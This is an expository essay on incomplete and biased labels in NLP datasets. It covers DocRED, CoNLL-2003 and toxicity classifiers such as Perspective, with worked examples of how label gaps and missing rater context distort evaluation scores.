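To label the facts in a document, annotators first have to find them, which sentence inference did not require. If they overlook a fact and a system finds it, the scoring program counts the system's answer as an error. (Labels can also lack context or hide disagreement among annotators, which the next case covers.)

Extraction usually involves two tasks. Named entity recognition means finding the names in a text and giving each a type. *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task* (Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder, 2003) gives the example of a sentence in which "Ekeus" is a person, "U.N." an organisation and "Baghdad" a location. The CoNLL-2003 dataset also has a fourth type for miscellaneous names. Relation extraction means finding which entities are connected and how. Its output is a list of triples, such as (Riddarhuset,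 country, Sweden).

That triple comes from DocRED, a widely used dataset for extracting relations from whole documents. Yao, Ye and colleagues (2019) built it from the opening sections of Wikipedia articles. One sentence of the source article places Riddarhuset in Stockholm and another calls Stockholm the capital of Sweden, so a reader has to combine them to learn that Riddarhuset is in Sweden. At least 40.7% of the facts in DocRED require reading more than one sentence.

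### Why annotators miss facts

A document with n entities has n(n − 1) ordered pairs of entities, so ten entities make 90 pairs and twenty make 380. DocRED has 96 relation types and an average of 19.5 entities per document. To check every pair for every relation type in a document with twenty entities, an annotator would have to make 380 × 96 = 36,480 yes-or-no decisions, and the answer would nearly always be no.

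Yao and colleagues therefore had software suggest candidates. Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia, stores facts as triples. If Wikidata listed a relation between two entities that appeared in the same article, the software suggested that relation, whether or not the article mentioned it. Producing labels from a database this way is called distant supervision. This method gave 19.9 suggestions per document, and a relation extraction model added 7.8 more. Annotators had to delete the suggestions that the text did not support and add any missing facts. This left about 12.5 triples per document.

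In *Does Recommend-Revise Produce Reliable Annotations?*, Huang, Hao and colleagues (2022) tested how well this worked. They obtained the original suggestions and had two experts relabel 96 of the documents without using them. The experts checked every pair of entities, which took about half an hour per document.

| Labels for the same 96 documents | Number of facts |
|---|---|
| Machine suggestions that the annotators kept | 1,167 |
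| DocRED, after the annotators' additions | 1,214 |
| Experts' labels, combined with DocRED's | 3,308 |

The suggestions had missed 2,141 facts, and the annotators had added only 47 of them, or about 2%. Those 47 were mostly easy to spot. In about 45% of them, both entities appeared in the same sentence, compared with about 20% of all missing facts.

The procedure explains much of this. An annotator can check a suggestion by looking for evidence about one pair, but finding everything else means going through all the pairs, which the suggestions were supposed to make unnecessary. Honest readers who added whatever they happened to notice would produce the same pattern, though Huang and colleagues accuse the annotators of only "pretending" to look.

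DocRED's missing labels also reflect gaps in Wikidata. The dataset lists the actor Michael Imperioli as a cast member of "The Sopranos" and "Law & Order" but not of "Detroit 1-8-7" or "Mad Dogs", although its article about him describes all four series in much the same way. The two omitted series are less popular and have far fewer entries in Wikidata.

### Two ways of relabelling

Tan, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting DocRED*, relabelled 4,053 documents to create Re-DocRED. They again used machine suggestions, but from better models. They trained three leading models on three quarters of the documents and used them to suggest triples for the remaining quarter, repeating this until every document had suggestions. Two people checked each suggestion, and a third settled disagreements. The 1,000 documents reserved for evaluation went through a second round. Finally, the team added facts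 that followed logically from others, for example that B is A's sibling if A is B's.

The number of facts (triples) labeled per evaluation document rose from 12.3 to 34.7, so DocRED had been missing nearly two thirds of them. For example, in an article about the song "I Knew You Were Trouble", it listed only one of the two producers. The second round still added 6 facts per document, so a third round would probably have added more.

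The two teams disagree about which method is better. Tan and colleagues examined the 96 documents that the experts had relabelled from scratch and judged 293 of the 2,057 added facts to be wrong, compared with 76 of the 2,067 in their own version. For example, the experts had mistaken the years people attended a school for their dates of birth and death. Labelling from scratch also cost three times as much per document.

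Tan's team was judging a rival's work, but people plausibly make fewer mistakes when they check one specific claim at a time. The weakness of the team's method is that a fact none of the three models suggested could easily stay missing from the labels. A new model with the same blind spots would then not be penalized for missing it. A small sample labelled from scratch can reveal such gaps, so it is useful even if it contains more mistakes.

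Scores rose sharply when the team trained and tested models on the new labels:

| Model | F1, trained and tested on DocRED | F1, trained and tested on Re-DocRED |
|---|---|---|
| JEREX | 59.0% | 72.6% |
| ATLOP | 63.2% | 77.6% |
| DocuNET | 63.6% | 77.9% |
| KD-DocRE | 64.1% | 78.3% |

JEREX was not used to suggest triples, yet it gained nearly as much as the other models. The gains therefore can't come mainly from testing models on labels they had helped select. But the training and test labels change together in the table, and the two changes have different effects.

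### How missing labels distort precision and recall

Suppose a set of documents contains N true facts, and annotators labelled a share c of them and labelled nothing false. A system outputs M facts, of which T are true. Its true precision is P = T/M and its true recall is R = T/N.

Now assume that whether a fact has a label is independent of whether the system finds it. On average, cT of the system's true outputs will then have labels, and the score against those labels will be

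measured precision = cT / M = c × P

measured recall = cT / cN = T / N = R

Precision shrinks by the factor c, while recall comes out right. With 1,000 true facts, 400 of them labelled, and a system that outputs 800 facts of which 720 are true:

| | Against all true facts | Against the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs | 720 | 0.4 × 720 = 288 |
| Precision | 720 / 800 = 90% | 288 / 800 = 36% |
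| Recall | 720 / 1,000 = 72% | 288 / 400 = 72% |
| F1 | 0.80 | 0.48 |

Someone who saw only the last column would think that nearly two thirds of the output was wrong.

In practice, annotators and systems tend to miss the same facts. Suppose half of the 1,000 facts are easy and half are hard, and annotators labelled 70% of the easy ones but only 10% of the hard ones. The system still outputs 800 facts, 720 of them true, but it also does better on the easy ones.

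| | True facts | Labelled | Found by the system | Found and labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 500 | 350 | 450 | 315 |
| Hard | 500 | 50 | 270 | 27 |
| Total | 1,000 | 400 | 720 | 342 |

Measured precision is now 342/800, or 43%, and measured recall is 342/400, or 86%. Precision is still far too low, though less so than before, and recall is now too high. In general, if f is the labelled share of the true facts that the system finds,

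measured precision = f × P

measured recall = (f / c) × R

The first example is the special case in which f equals c.

The 96 documents that Huang and colleagues relabelled make it possible to check the independence assumption on real data. They trained ATLOP on DocRED and scored it against both sets of labels:

| | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Against DocRED's labels | 66.3% | 59.1% |
| Against the relabelled documents | 90.3% | 29.5% |

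DocRED's labels cover 1,214 of the 3,308 facts, so c is 0.37. If ATLOP had been equally likely to find labelled and unlabelled facts, its precision against DocRED's labels would have been about 33% and its recall would have stayed at 29.5%. Its actual precision was 66.3%, so f, the share of its correct answers that DocRED had labelled, was 66.3/90.3, or 0.73. ATLOP had learned from labels with the same gaps, so it mostly found the kinds of fact that annotators had labelled. It found 59% of the facts in DocRED's labels, with a third of its output counted as wrong, but fewer than 30% of the facts in the fuller labels, with a tenth counted as wrong.

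Incomplete labels can even give the worse of two systems a higher score. *When Does Consistency Pay Off?* (2026) compares the DocRED and Re-DocRED labels for 998 evaluation documents. DocRED has 12,275 triples, Re-DocRED has 34,631, and about 11,900 appear in both. A system that reproduced Re-DocRED's labels perfectly would therefore score 34% precision and 97% recall against DocRED's labels, an F1 of about 0.51. ATLOP, despite its omissions, scored 0.63 against DocRED's labels on almost the same documents. Researchers still use both datasets, as *Relation as a Prior* (2025) does, so it matters which one a score refers to.

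### Training on missing labels

Missing labels also harm training, because most training methods treat everything unlabelled as a negative example, so the model learns to leave out correct facts. To isolate this effect, Tan and colleagues trained KD-DocRE on each version of the dataset and tested it on Re-DocRED. It found 32% of the facts with 92% precision after training on DocRED, compared with 69% at 90% precision after training on Re-DocRED.

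Li, Liu and Shi (2020), in *Empirical Analysis of Unlabeled Entity Problem in Named Entity Recognition*, tested whether missing labels harm a model by reducing the number of correct examples or by introducing false negatives, which are entities marked as non-entities. They randomly deleted entity labels from the CoNLL-2003 training data and trained two versions of a BERT model. The ordinary version was trained to treat the deleted entities as non-entities. The adjusted version ignored them during training, which was possible only because the researchers knew which labels they had deleted. As more labels were deleted, the ordinary version got much worse while the adjusted version declined slowly, so the false negatives caused most of the decline.

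Outside such an experiment, nobody knows which entities are missing. The proposed remedy, negative sampling, doesn't require that knowledge. Take the sentence "Jack and Mary are from New York", in which the annotator labelled only "Jack":

1. List every unbroken run of words, called a span. A sentence of n words has n(n + 1)/2 spans, so this one has 28.
2. Set aside the labelled entity. Of the 27 spans left, "Mary" and "New York" are really entities.
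3. Draw a few of the 27 at random. The number is 0.35 × n, rounded up, which is 3 here.
4. Train the model to label "Jack" as a person and the three drawn spans as non-entities. The other 24 spans have no influence.

The chance that a draw includes "Mary" is 3/27, or 11%, whereas ordinary training would always use it as a negative example. In a sentence of 30 words with one labelled entity, the chance is 11/464, or about 2%. The chance is lower in longer sentences because the number of spans grows with the square of the sentence length, while the number drawn grows only linearly. Drawing too many spans brings back the false negatives, but the model has little to learn from if it gets too few.

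| Share of training entities deleted | F1, ordinary BERT tagger | F1, negative sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90.7% | 91.4% |
| 40% | 82.9% | 89.7% |
| 60% | 63.8% | 87.7% |

The two models also differ in design, since the ordinary tagger labels single words and the other labels spans. But Li and colleagues also compared their model with a version that never sampled a deleted entity, and their model's F1 was at most 2.5% lower. Sampling had therefore removed nearly all of the harm from false negatives.

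That experiment deleted entities at random, which is not how real annotators miss facts. The same idea helped less on DocRED. When Tan's team trained KD-DocRE with only 10% of the negative pairs, its recall on Re-DocRED rose from 32% to 52%, but its precision fell from 92% to 78%. Its F1 rose from 48% to 62%, still well below the 78% it reached with better labels.

### CoNLL-2003: correcting an old test and replacing its articles

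CoNLL-2003 uses Reuters news articles from the 1990s, and researchers have tested entity recognisers on it for two decades. Its annotators had a much easier job than DocRED's because they had only four entity types to label and no pairs of entities to check. Rücker and Akbik (2023) still changed 7.0% of the CoNLL-2003 labels in *CleanCoNLL*, and 9.4% of those in the test set. Most of the changes corrected the type of an entity that already had a label. In a football report, for example, "CHINA" means the national team and should be labelled as an organisation, but the original annotators had not labelled such names consistently.

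The researchers used two checks to correct the labels. An older dataset had linked many names in these articles to Wikipedia pages, and the researchers derived an entity type from each page (the page of a national team implies an organisation). They also divided all the names into 20 batches. For each batch, they trained a model on the sentences that contained none of that batch's names and had it label the remaining sentences, so that it couldn't repeat a label it had memorised. Annotators inspected every disagreement between the model and the existing label. The first round flagged 1,020 labels, and the annotators changed 521 of them.

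The best F1 rose from about 94% on the original labels to 97% on the corrected ones. Rücker and Akbik also examined 100 answers from a leading model that were scored as errors on each version. The model was right and the label was wrong in 47 cases on the original labels, compared with 6 on the corrected ones. A half-point difference in F1 between two leading models on the original test could therefore easily come from mistakes in the labels. Rücker and Akbik both corrected the labels and judged the errors, which may make the corrected version look somewhat better than it is.

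Even with corrected labels, the CoNLL-2003 test articles still date from 1996. In *Do CoNLL-2003 Named Entity Taggers Still Work Well in 2023?*, Liu and Ritter (2022) built a second test set from Reuters articles of 5 to 7 December 2020, because the original set comes almost entirely from the same days in 1996. They mixed in some of the old articles while annotating, and their labels for these agreed with the original ones at an F1 of 95.5%, so the two sets follow nearly the same conventions. They then trained more than 20 models on the original training data and tested each on both sets. The changes in the table are relative to the score on the 1996 articles.

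| Model | Latest text used in pretraining | Change in F1 on 2020 articles |
|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM-CRF | 2014 | −20.25% |
| Stanford NLP | none | −13.25% |
| SciBERT (scientific papers) | 2019 | −8.94% |
| Flair | 2014 | −5.57% |
| BERT, large | 2018 | −2.01% |
| RoBERTa, large | 2019 | +0.64% |
| LUKE, large | 2019 | +1.10% |

The older models might have done worse because of adaptive overfitting, meaning that researchers had spent years choosing designs by their scores on the 1996 test. Liu and Ritter present two pieces of evidence against this. Across the models, each extra point on the old test went with about 2.7 extra points on the new one, whereas overfitting should have made gains on the new test smaller. However, the better models had also tended to be trained on more recent text, which weakens this evidence. The second piece of evidence avoids that problem. Liu and Ritter shuffled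 all the 1990s articles into new training and test sets, and 15 of 17 models did at least as well on the reshuffled test set as on the original one. They tried only one shuffle, though, and it may have produced an easy test set.

The age of the pretraining text explains more. ELMo, a model pretrained on news up to 2011, lost 5.7% on the new articles. When Liu and Ritter pretrained it again on news from 2016 to 2019 and trained it on the same 1990s labels, the loss shrank to 1.4%. Recent text isn't enough by itself, as SciBERT shows. Larger models and newer designs also did better. The training labels were equally old in every case, so old labels can still be useful to a model pretrained on newer text.

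This test used text from a different year but kept the same news agency, genre and four entity types. Liu and Ritter acknowledge that performance may be worse on kinds of text that did not exist in 1996, such as tweets.

### When the list of types does not fit

The four entity types in CoNLL-2003 are of little use to an online shop. One e-commerce dataset used by Li and colleagues has the types brand, product, model, material and specification. A news tagger has no label for "stainless steel", and it would label "Apple" as an organisation when the shop needs it labelled as a brand. This is a change in p(y|x), and a high score on news does not reveal it.

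The shop therefore needs new labels, and the usual shortcuts for producing them leave some out. The e-commerce dataset has 1,200 training sentences labelled by people and 2,500 labelled by matching the text against a dictionary of 927 entries. Any product in those 2,500 sentences that isn't in the dictionary becomes a false negative. Negative sampling reached an F1 of 66% on this dataset, above the earlier best of 64% but far below the scores on news.

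Lists of relations have the same limitation. DocRED uses 96 of Wikidata's more than 9,000 relation types, and the relation between a building and its architect is not one of them. When the experts relabelled an article about the architect David Chipperfield, they recorded him as the "creator" of six museums and galleries. Tan and colleagues count all six as mistakes, because Wikidata gives "creator" a different meaning. By that rule, the correct label for each pair is no relation. A system can therefore get a perfect score without extracting the most useful facts in the article, and relabelling with the same list would not reveal the omission.

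### Language models as extractors and annotators

A large language model can take a new list of types in its prompt, so the shop no longer has to train a tagger from scratch. But the model still has to follow the conventions for applying those types. CoNLL-2003, for example, labels adjectives derived from names as miscellaneous. *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition* (2026) reports that LLaMA3.1-8B, a small open model, labelled "Permian" as a location, which is reasonable but breaks that rule. The model also tended to label too much, whereas omissions made up 45.5% of the errors of an older BERT-based system. Where the gold labels are incomplete, some of a model's extra answers will be correct but counted as errors, so its measured precision will be too low.

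Extracting relations is much harder when a system must also find the entities. *DocIE@XLLM25* (2025) tested a pipeline that does both by prompting a language model with synthetic examples. On Re-DocRED, it found under 2% of the relations, with a precision of 14%. These scores are not comparable with KD-DocRE's, because KD-DocRE was given the entities in advance. The pipeline found only 26% of the entity mentions and often failed to produce valid output, so its results are poor evidence of what current models can do at their best.

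Developers also use language models to produce the labels. In *Universal NER v2* (2026), human annotators marked 682 entities in a set of English sentences and a GPT model marked 1,262, apparently because it included many generic mentions of organisations. In Hebrew and Korean, all three models tested marked 30% to 60% fewer entities than people did, so a score for English labels is a poor guide to the quality of labels in another language. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026) compares three ways of having models label OntoNotes, another standard entity dataset. The labels reached an F1 of only 61% to 71%. Missing entities, the problem that negative sampling was meant to solve in training, made up between 31% and 58% of the errors.

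A model can also review existing labels. *Scaling Performance and Low-Resource Annotation with Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2026) found that recall dropped notably when a model received an open-ended request to correct its own annotations. The paper therefore splits the review into three tasks, which are removing false entities, adding missing ones and correcting entity types.

It is harder to tell whether such a review has found everything. For *FiNERweb* (2025), a multilingual dataset with machine-made labels, researchers used the model Qwen-235B to check a sample, and it marked about 6% of the entities as missing. That figure could be too low if Qwen-235B misses the same entities as the model that made the labels, just as ATLOP missed the same facts as DocRED's annotators.

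Human labels can also be an unreliable standard for judging machine labels. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) examined related tasks, such as marking errors or propaganda in a text. Reviewers who did not know the source of each annotation judged about half of the models' annotations correct, but these correct annotations had only 24% overlap with the human ones. The researchers also checked a sample of the human annotations for one of the tasks and judged only 45% of them correct.

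## Detecting abusive language: dialect and context missing from the labels

Whether a comment is abusive can depend on who wrote it, to whom and in reply to what. Websites use toxicity classifiers to find comments that moderators should remove or review, but most of these programs were trained on labels from people who didn't have that information. An annotator who missed a fact in DocRED could have found it by rereading the document, but rereading a comment is less help when the context is missing.

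The best-known tool for detecting abusive language is Perspective, a free service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched in 2017. A website sends it a comment and receives a toxicity score between 0 and 1. At its peak, it processed 500 million requests a day, according to *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026).

### How crowd workers rate comments

An early Jigsaw dataset contains 127,820 comments from the talk pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. Raters marked each comment as toxic or not. Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave the discussion. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the instructions to raters were looser, because either rudeness or the likely effect on readers was enough for a comment to count as toxic. The raters were given only the comment's text, which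 is also the classifier's only input.

Suppose a phrase occurs 1,000 times on a site, 900 times as a greeting between friends and 100 times as an insult from a stranger. A classifier given only the phrase must either flag every use, raising 900 false alarms, or flag none, missing 100 insults. More training text of the same kind will not help. Now suppose the raters know the phrase only as an insult. They mark every use as toxic, and the classifier learns to flag every use. In an in-domain test labeled by the same raters, all 1,000 answers are scored as correct.

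### Identity words

Some early failures arose because the training data contained too few ordinary uses of a word. Jigsaw's first models gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, traced this to the talk-page data, where "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. About 9.6% of the comments in their test set were toxic. If the training data had the same share, about 58% of the comments containing "gay" were toxic (0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005). This could happen even if the raters labelled every comment correctly, which makes it a dataset artefact like those in sentence inference.

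Dixon and colleagues put 51 identity terms into templates such as "I am a [term] person, ask me anything" and "I hate all [term]". This gave them 77,000 test sentences, half of them toxic. They then compared the false positive rate (FPR), the share of non-toxic sentences that a model flags, for each term t with the rate for the whole set:

false positive equality difference = Σₜ | FPR − FPRₜ |

The sum is zero if the model mislabels non-toxic sentences as toxic equally often for every term. A second sum, calculated the same way, covers false negatives, the toxic sentences that a model misses.

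They trained three versions of one neural network, ten times each. The baseline learned from the talk-page comments alone. For the second version, they added 4,620 samples of Wikipedia article text containing the identity terms most associated with toxicity. They assumed this text was non-toxic, and a check of 1,000 samples found that 99.5% of them were. For the third version, a control, they instead added 4,620 random samples from Wikipedia articles. The AUC in the table is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-toxic one.

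| Training data | AUC, ordinary test set | AUC, templates | False positive difference | False negative difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments only | 0.960 | 0.952 | 74.1 | 36.7 |
| With random text | 0.957 | 0.946 | 77.7 | 36.9 |
| With identity terms | 0.959 | 0.960 | 52.9 | 30.7 |

(The sums are larger than 51 terms could produce in one run, so they presumably cover all ten runs. Only their relative size matters.)

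The targeted text cut the false positive difference by 29%, while random text did not reduce it. The baseline and the improved model score almost the same on the ordinary test set, so a team choosing between them by that score would have no reason to prefer the less biased one.

Reporting a separate AUC for each group can also hide the problem. Dixon and colleagues imagine a model that ranks comments well within each of three groups, those mentioning "tall", "average" and "short" people, with an AUC of 0.93 in each, but raises the score of every comment about short people. A website that applies one threshold to all comments will then flag many harmless comments about short people. The AUC for all three groups together is only 0.79, which shows that there is a problem but not which group it affects. Their solution, pinned AUC, is calculated on the comments about one group mixed with an equally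 large sample of all comments. It is 0.79 for "short" and 0.84 for the other two. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues later developed further measures that need no threshold in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019), and tested them on real comments in which crowd workers had marked references to identity.

### Behavioural tests: CheckList and HateCheck

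The identity templates are an early example of behavioural testing, in which a tester feeds a program inputs designed to check one ability at a time, without looking at how it works inside. Software engineers have long tested programs this way. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) turned the idea into a general method for language systems called CheckList. The tester lists the abilities a task requires, such as handling negation or typing errors, and tries to write three types of test for each. The examples below apply them to abusive language.

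| Type | What the tester checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | Simple inputs get the right label | "No Muslim deserves to die" is not hateful |
| Invariance | A harmless change leaves the output the same | Replacing "gay" with "straight" in "I am a gay man" does not change the toxicity score |
| Directional | A change moves the output the expected way | Adding "You make me sick" to a comment does not lower its toxicity score |

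Invariance and directional tests compare two outputs of the same program and need no gold labels, so a website can run them on its own users' comments. But Ribeiro and colleagues list annotator bias among the problems that CheckList cannot address directly.

In the CheckList user study, 18 practitioners spent two hours looking for faults in a program that recognises duplicate questions. On average, those without CheckList found 2.2 faults worth investigating, those given its list of abilities found 5.5, and those also given its templates found 6.2. The list seems to have helped more than the templates.

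Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) created *HateCheck*, a set of 29 minimum functionality tests for hate speech, which they defined as abuse aimed at a protected group or at people for belonging to one. They drew on earlier research and on interviews with 21 employees of organisations that work on online hate. The tests contain 3,728 short English texts. Eighteen of the tests cover different forms of hate, and the other eleven contain harmless texts that resemble hateful ones.

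They tested Perspective and another commercial product, SiftNinja, in December 2020 and January 2021, using Perspective's score for attacks on identity with a cutoff of 50%. They also fine-tuned BERT on two widely used collections of labelled tweets, one with about 25,000 tweets and one with about 100,000. These are some of the results, as the share of texts that each program classified correctly:

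| Test | Right label | BERT, 25,000 tweets | BERT, 100,000 tweets | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate [group]" | hateful | 89% | 91% | 99% | 8% |
| Slur used as an insult | hateful | 60% | 41% | 66% | 50% |
| Slur reclaimed by the group it once insulted | not hateful | 40% | 33% | 28% | 19% |
| "No [group] deserves to die" | not hateful | 13% | 12% | 4% | 96% |
| Hate quoted in order to condemn it | not hateful | 27% | 33% | 16% | 80% |
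| "I live with two [group]" | not hateful | 21% | 59% | 84% | 100% |
| "I love [group]" | not hateful | 22% | 53% | 54% | 100% |

SiftNinja's high scores on harmless texts mean little, since it caught only 9% of the hateful ones. Perspective had the best overall accuracy, 77%. The other three programs were less accurate than one that flagged everything, which would have scored 69% because that share of HateCheck's texts is hateful. Perspective caught almost all plain statements of hatred, but it also wrongly flagged nearly every sentence that negated one. Anyone who quotes abuse to object to it would have had trouble with these programs, and several interviewees had complained about this.

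The two BERT models had almost the same F1 on held-out tweets from their own collections, 0.71 and 0.70 when averaged over the two labels, but HateCheck showed that they had different faults. The first model correctly classified only 35% of the template sentences about women, hateful and harmless, against 69% to 74% for other groups, although the sentences differed only in the name of the group. The second did worst on sentences about disabled people, at 37%. The two models share a design, so the difference probably comes from their training data.

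HateCheck has the usual limits of a challenge set, and hateful texts are far more common in it than in the two training collections, where they make up 5% to 6% of the tweets. Its tests also lack surrounding conversation and information about the speaker, which matters most for reclaimed slurs, because the same word can be an attack when someone outside the group uses it.

### African American English

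African American English (AAE) is a dialect spoken by many, but not all, African Americans and by some other people. Some of its everyday expressions contain words that outsiders consider rude. "I saw his ass yesterday" means the same as "I saw him yesterday", but Perspective gave the first a toxicity score of 95% and the second 6%. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined whether this difference came from the labels in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*.

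They used the same two collections of tweets that Röttger and colleagues later used. Software estimated the probability that each tweet was in AAE from its words. That probability correlated with the label "offensive" at 0.42 in the smaller collection and with "abusive" at 0.35 in the larger. This alone does not prove that raters misjudged the dialect. The smaller collection came from a Twitter search for terms in a hate speech database, which may have brought in an unusual sample of AAE.

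Sap and colleagues next trained a classifier on each collection and tested it on held-out tweets:

| | AAE | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller collection: accuracy | 94.3% | 87.5% |
| Smaller collection: other tweets flagged as offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Larger collection: accuracy | 81.4% | 82.7% |
| Larger collection: other tweets flagged as abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |

In the smaller collection, accuracy was higher on AAE even though the classifier wrongly flagged harmless AAE tweets five times as often. Raters had marked 77% of the whole collection as offensive, and probably a higher share of the AAE tweets, so a classifier could score well on AAE by flagging nearly everything. Comparing accuracy alone would have suggested that the classifier favoured AAE speakers. Even the false positive rates leave out harmless tweets that raters had wrongly marked as offensive.

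The classifiers behaved similarly on two other collections of tweets. In one, of 56 million tweets, they were about twice as likely to label AAE tweets as offensive or abusive. In the other, where users had reported their race, tweets by African Americans were 1.5 times as likely to be labelled offensive. Reading these differences as bias assumes that the two groups' tweets are equally toxic on average, an assumption Sap and colleagues acknowledge they did not test. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found a similar bias in classifiers trained on five Twitter datasets.

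The best evidence that missing context affects the labels is a small trial by Sap and colleagues. They took 1,351 tweets and showed them to three separate sets of crowd workers. The control group saw only the text. A second group also saw the estimated dialect, with instructions to treat it as a sign of the author's race. A third was encouraged to consider the author's likely race. Each tweet received five ratings per condition. The table gives the share of ratings that answered "yes" for AAE tweets:

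| Information given to workers | Could be offensive to anyone | Offensive to you |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Likely race of the author | 30.1% | 18.0% |

Workers could also answer "maybe". When that answer counts as half a yes, both kinds of information significantly lowered the ratings in the first column, but only the author's likely race significantly lowered those in the second.

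The text was the same in every condition, so the extra information changed the ratings. Whether the ratings became more accurate is less clear. Sap and colleagues note that about 75% of the workers were White and that some may have answered more leniently to avoid seeming prejudiced. The trial had no ratings from AAE speakers who knew the context, which would have been a better standard. It also relied on software to guess dialect, and a website doing the same could misjudge individual writers.

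### What a majority vote removes

Even with full context, raters may disagree because they hold different views. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 people in the United States to rate 15 posts and answer questions about their beliefs. Raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to rate posts expressing prejudice against Black people as less racist (r = −0.57), while those who believed more strongly that hate speech does harm tended to rate them as more racist (r = 0.53). The rater's race mattered less, with Black raters giving these posts an average of 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness and White raters 3.59. Balancing a dataset's raters only by race would therefore leave much of the variation in place.

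A second study resembled ordinary data collection more closely, with 571 posts, 173 raters and six ratings per post. Raters with more racist beliefs again gave anti-Black posts lower ratings. Across the two studies, more conservative raters also tended to find AAE more toxic. Perspective's scores for anti-Black posts were closer to the ratings of people who scored high on the racist beliefs scale. These correlations do not show that changing a rater's beliefs would change the ratings, but they do show that the choice of raters affects what a classifier learns.

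Most datasets discard this information by recording only the majority answer. If a share p of all possible raters would call a post offensive, and five of them vote, the chance that the label is "offensive" is

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

| Share of possible raters who find the post offensive | Chance of the label "offensive" |
|---|---|
| 20% | 6% |
| 40% | 32% |
| 60% | 68% |
| 90% | 99% |

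For the posts in the middle rows, the label depends heavily on which five people voted. More raters would reduce the role of chance but worsen the loss in the top row. The 20% who find the post offensive might be scattered across the population, or they might be everyone in the group it attacks. With a large enough panel, the label is "not offensive" every time, and the dataset does not show who the 20% were.

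Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argues that the field wrongly treats disagreement between raters as noise. Some disagreement is genuine, because a question is subjective or has several plausible answers, and ignoring it affects the data, the models and the evaluation. A model trained on majority labels learns to be as confident about a post that divided its raters as about one they agreed on, and a test that uses majority labels rewards this.

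There is still a serious case for a single label. A platform must either leave a post up or take it down, and its users can reasonably expect the same rule to apply to everyone, whether the raters happen to be conservative or liberal. On this view, a platform should write down a policy, train raters to apply it, and ask them whether a post violates the policy rather than how they feel about the post.

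HateCheck gives this view some support. Ten trained annotators checked its texts and reached a kappa of 0.93, while the untrained workers in the 2019 trial reached 0.48 on whether a tweet could offend anyone and 0.30 on whether it offended them. But this comparison overstates the benefit of training, because Röttger and colleagues wrote their texts to be clear and left out subjects without broad consensus, such as hateful humour. They then removed the few texts on which annotators still disagreed. Their result shows that people can agree on clear cases, but those cases were not the main difficulty.

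A platform must make one decision about each post, but its training data can still keep every annotator's rating. The platform can then decide openly how much weight to give the people a post targets, and send posts that divide annotators to a human moderator. It can revise these rules later without paying for new labels. If the data contains only majority labels, these choices have already been made and the platform can't undo them. The effect of a biased score also depends on how the platform uses it. Dixon and colleagues observe that a model that scores comments containing "gay" too highly would silence people if a site removed high-scoring comments automatically. If moderators instead reviewed every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores, the same comments might appear sooner than others.

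### Recording who wrote and who labelled the text

Anyone using a dataset in a new setting needs to know whose language it contains and whose judgments its labels record. Bender and Friedman (2018), in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, propose that every dataset come with a written statement giving this information. They are concerned about technology built from the language of some populations and used on others, and they argue that data statements would let researchers say more precisely where their results apply. Tech Policy Lab's *Data Statements Guide* (2021) describes a revised format and best practices that came out of a 2020 workshop.

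HateCheck has a data statement that covers its annotators' training, background and demographics, but Perspective has no comparable record. Outsiders can measure how much more often Perspective flags African American English, but, as Hartmann and colleagues explain, they cannot tell whether the cause is who the raters were, what they were told or which comments they saw. A data statement does not correct labels, but a buyer would have learned from one that none of a classifier's labels came from the people whose comments it would judge.

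### Perspective's closure and the move to language models

Perspective will shut down on 31 December 2026. One reason Jigsaw gives in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* is that advances in AI have reduced demand for a standalone tool. Jigsaw stopped accepting access requests in February 2026 and will not help users move to another service. Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets so that researchers can still study Perspective.

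Those scores apply only to the period when they were collected, because Jigsaw retrained the model without giving its versions fixed names. Pozzobon and colleagues, cited by Hartmann and colleagues, rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, so the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. A researcher who compared an old score with a new one could have mistaken the change in the model for a change in the text.

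Perspective's scores also differ widely between languages. In a 2021 test cited by Hartmann and colleagues, it scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97. More recent work found that it rated German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. A single threshold would therefore be too lenient in one language and too strict in another. Test suites also need changes when they are adapted to other languages. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which covers ten languages, leaves out reclaimed slurs because most of these languages have no direct equivalents.

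Many of Perspective's possible successors are language models. Some, such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, take a written policy as part of the prompt, so a platform can state its own rule. The prompt can also include the earlier conversation and what is known about the speaker, which would supply the missing context but reduce users' privacy somewhat. The platform must still choose the rule, and Hartmann and colleagues warn that people track changes to prompts no more carefully than they tracked changes to models. Most of their evidence on dialects and languages concerns Perspective and older classifiers, so it cannot show how often current language models make the same mistakes.

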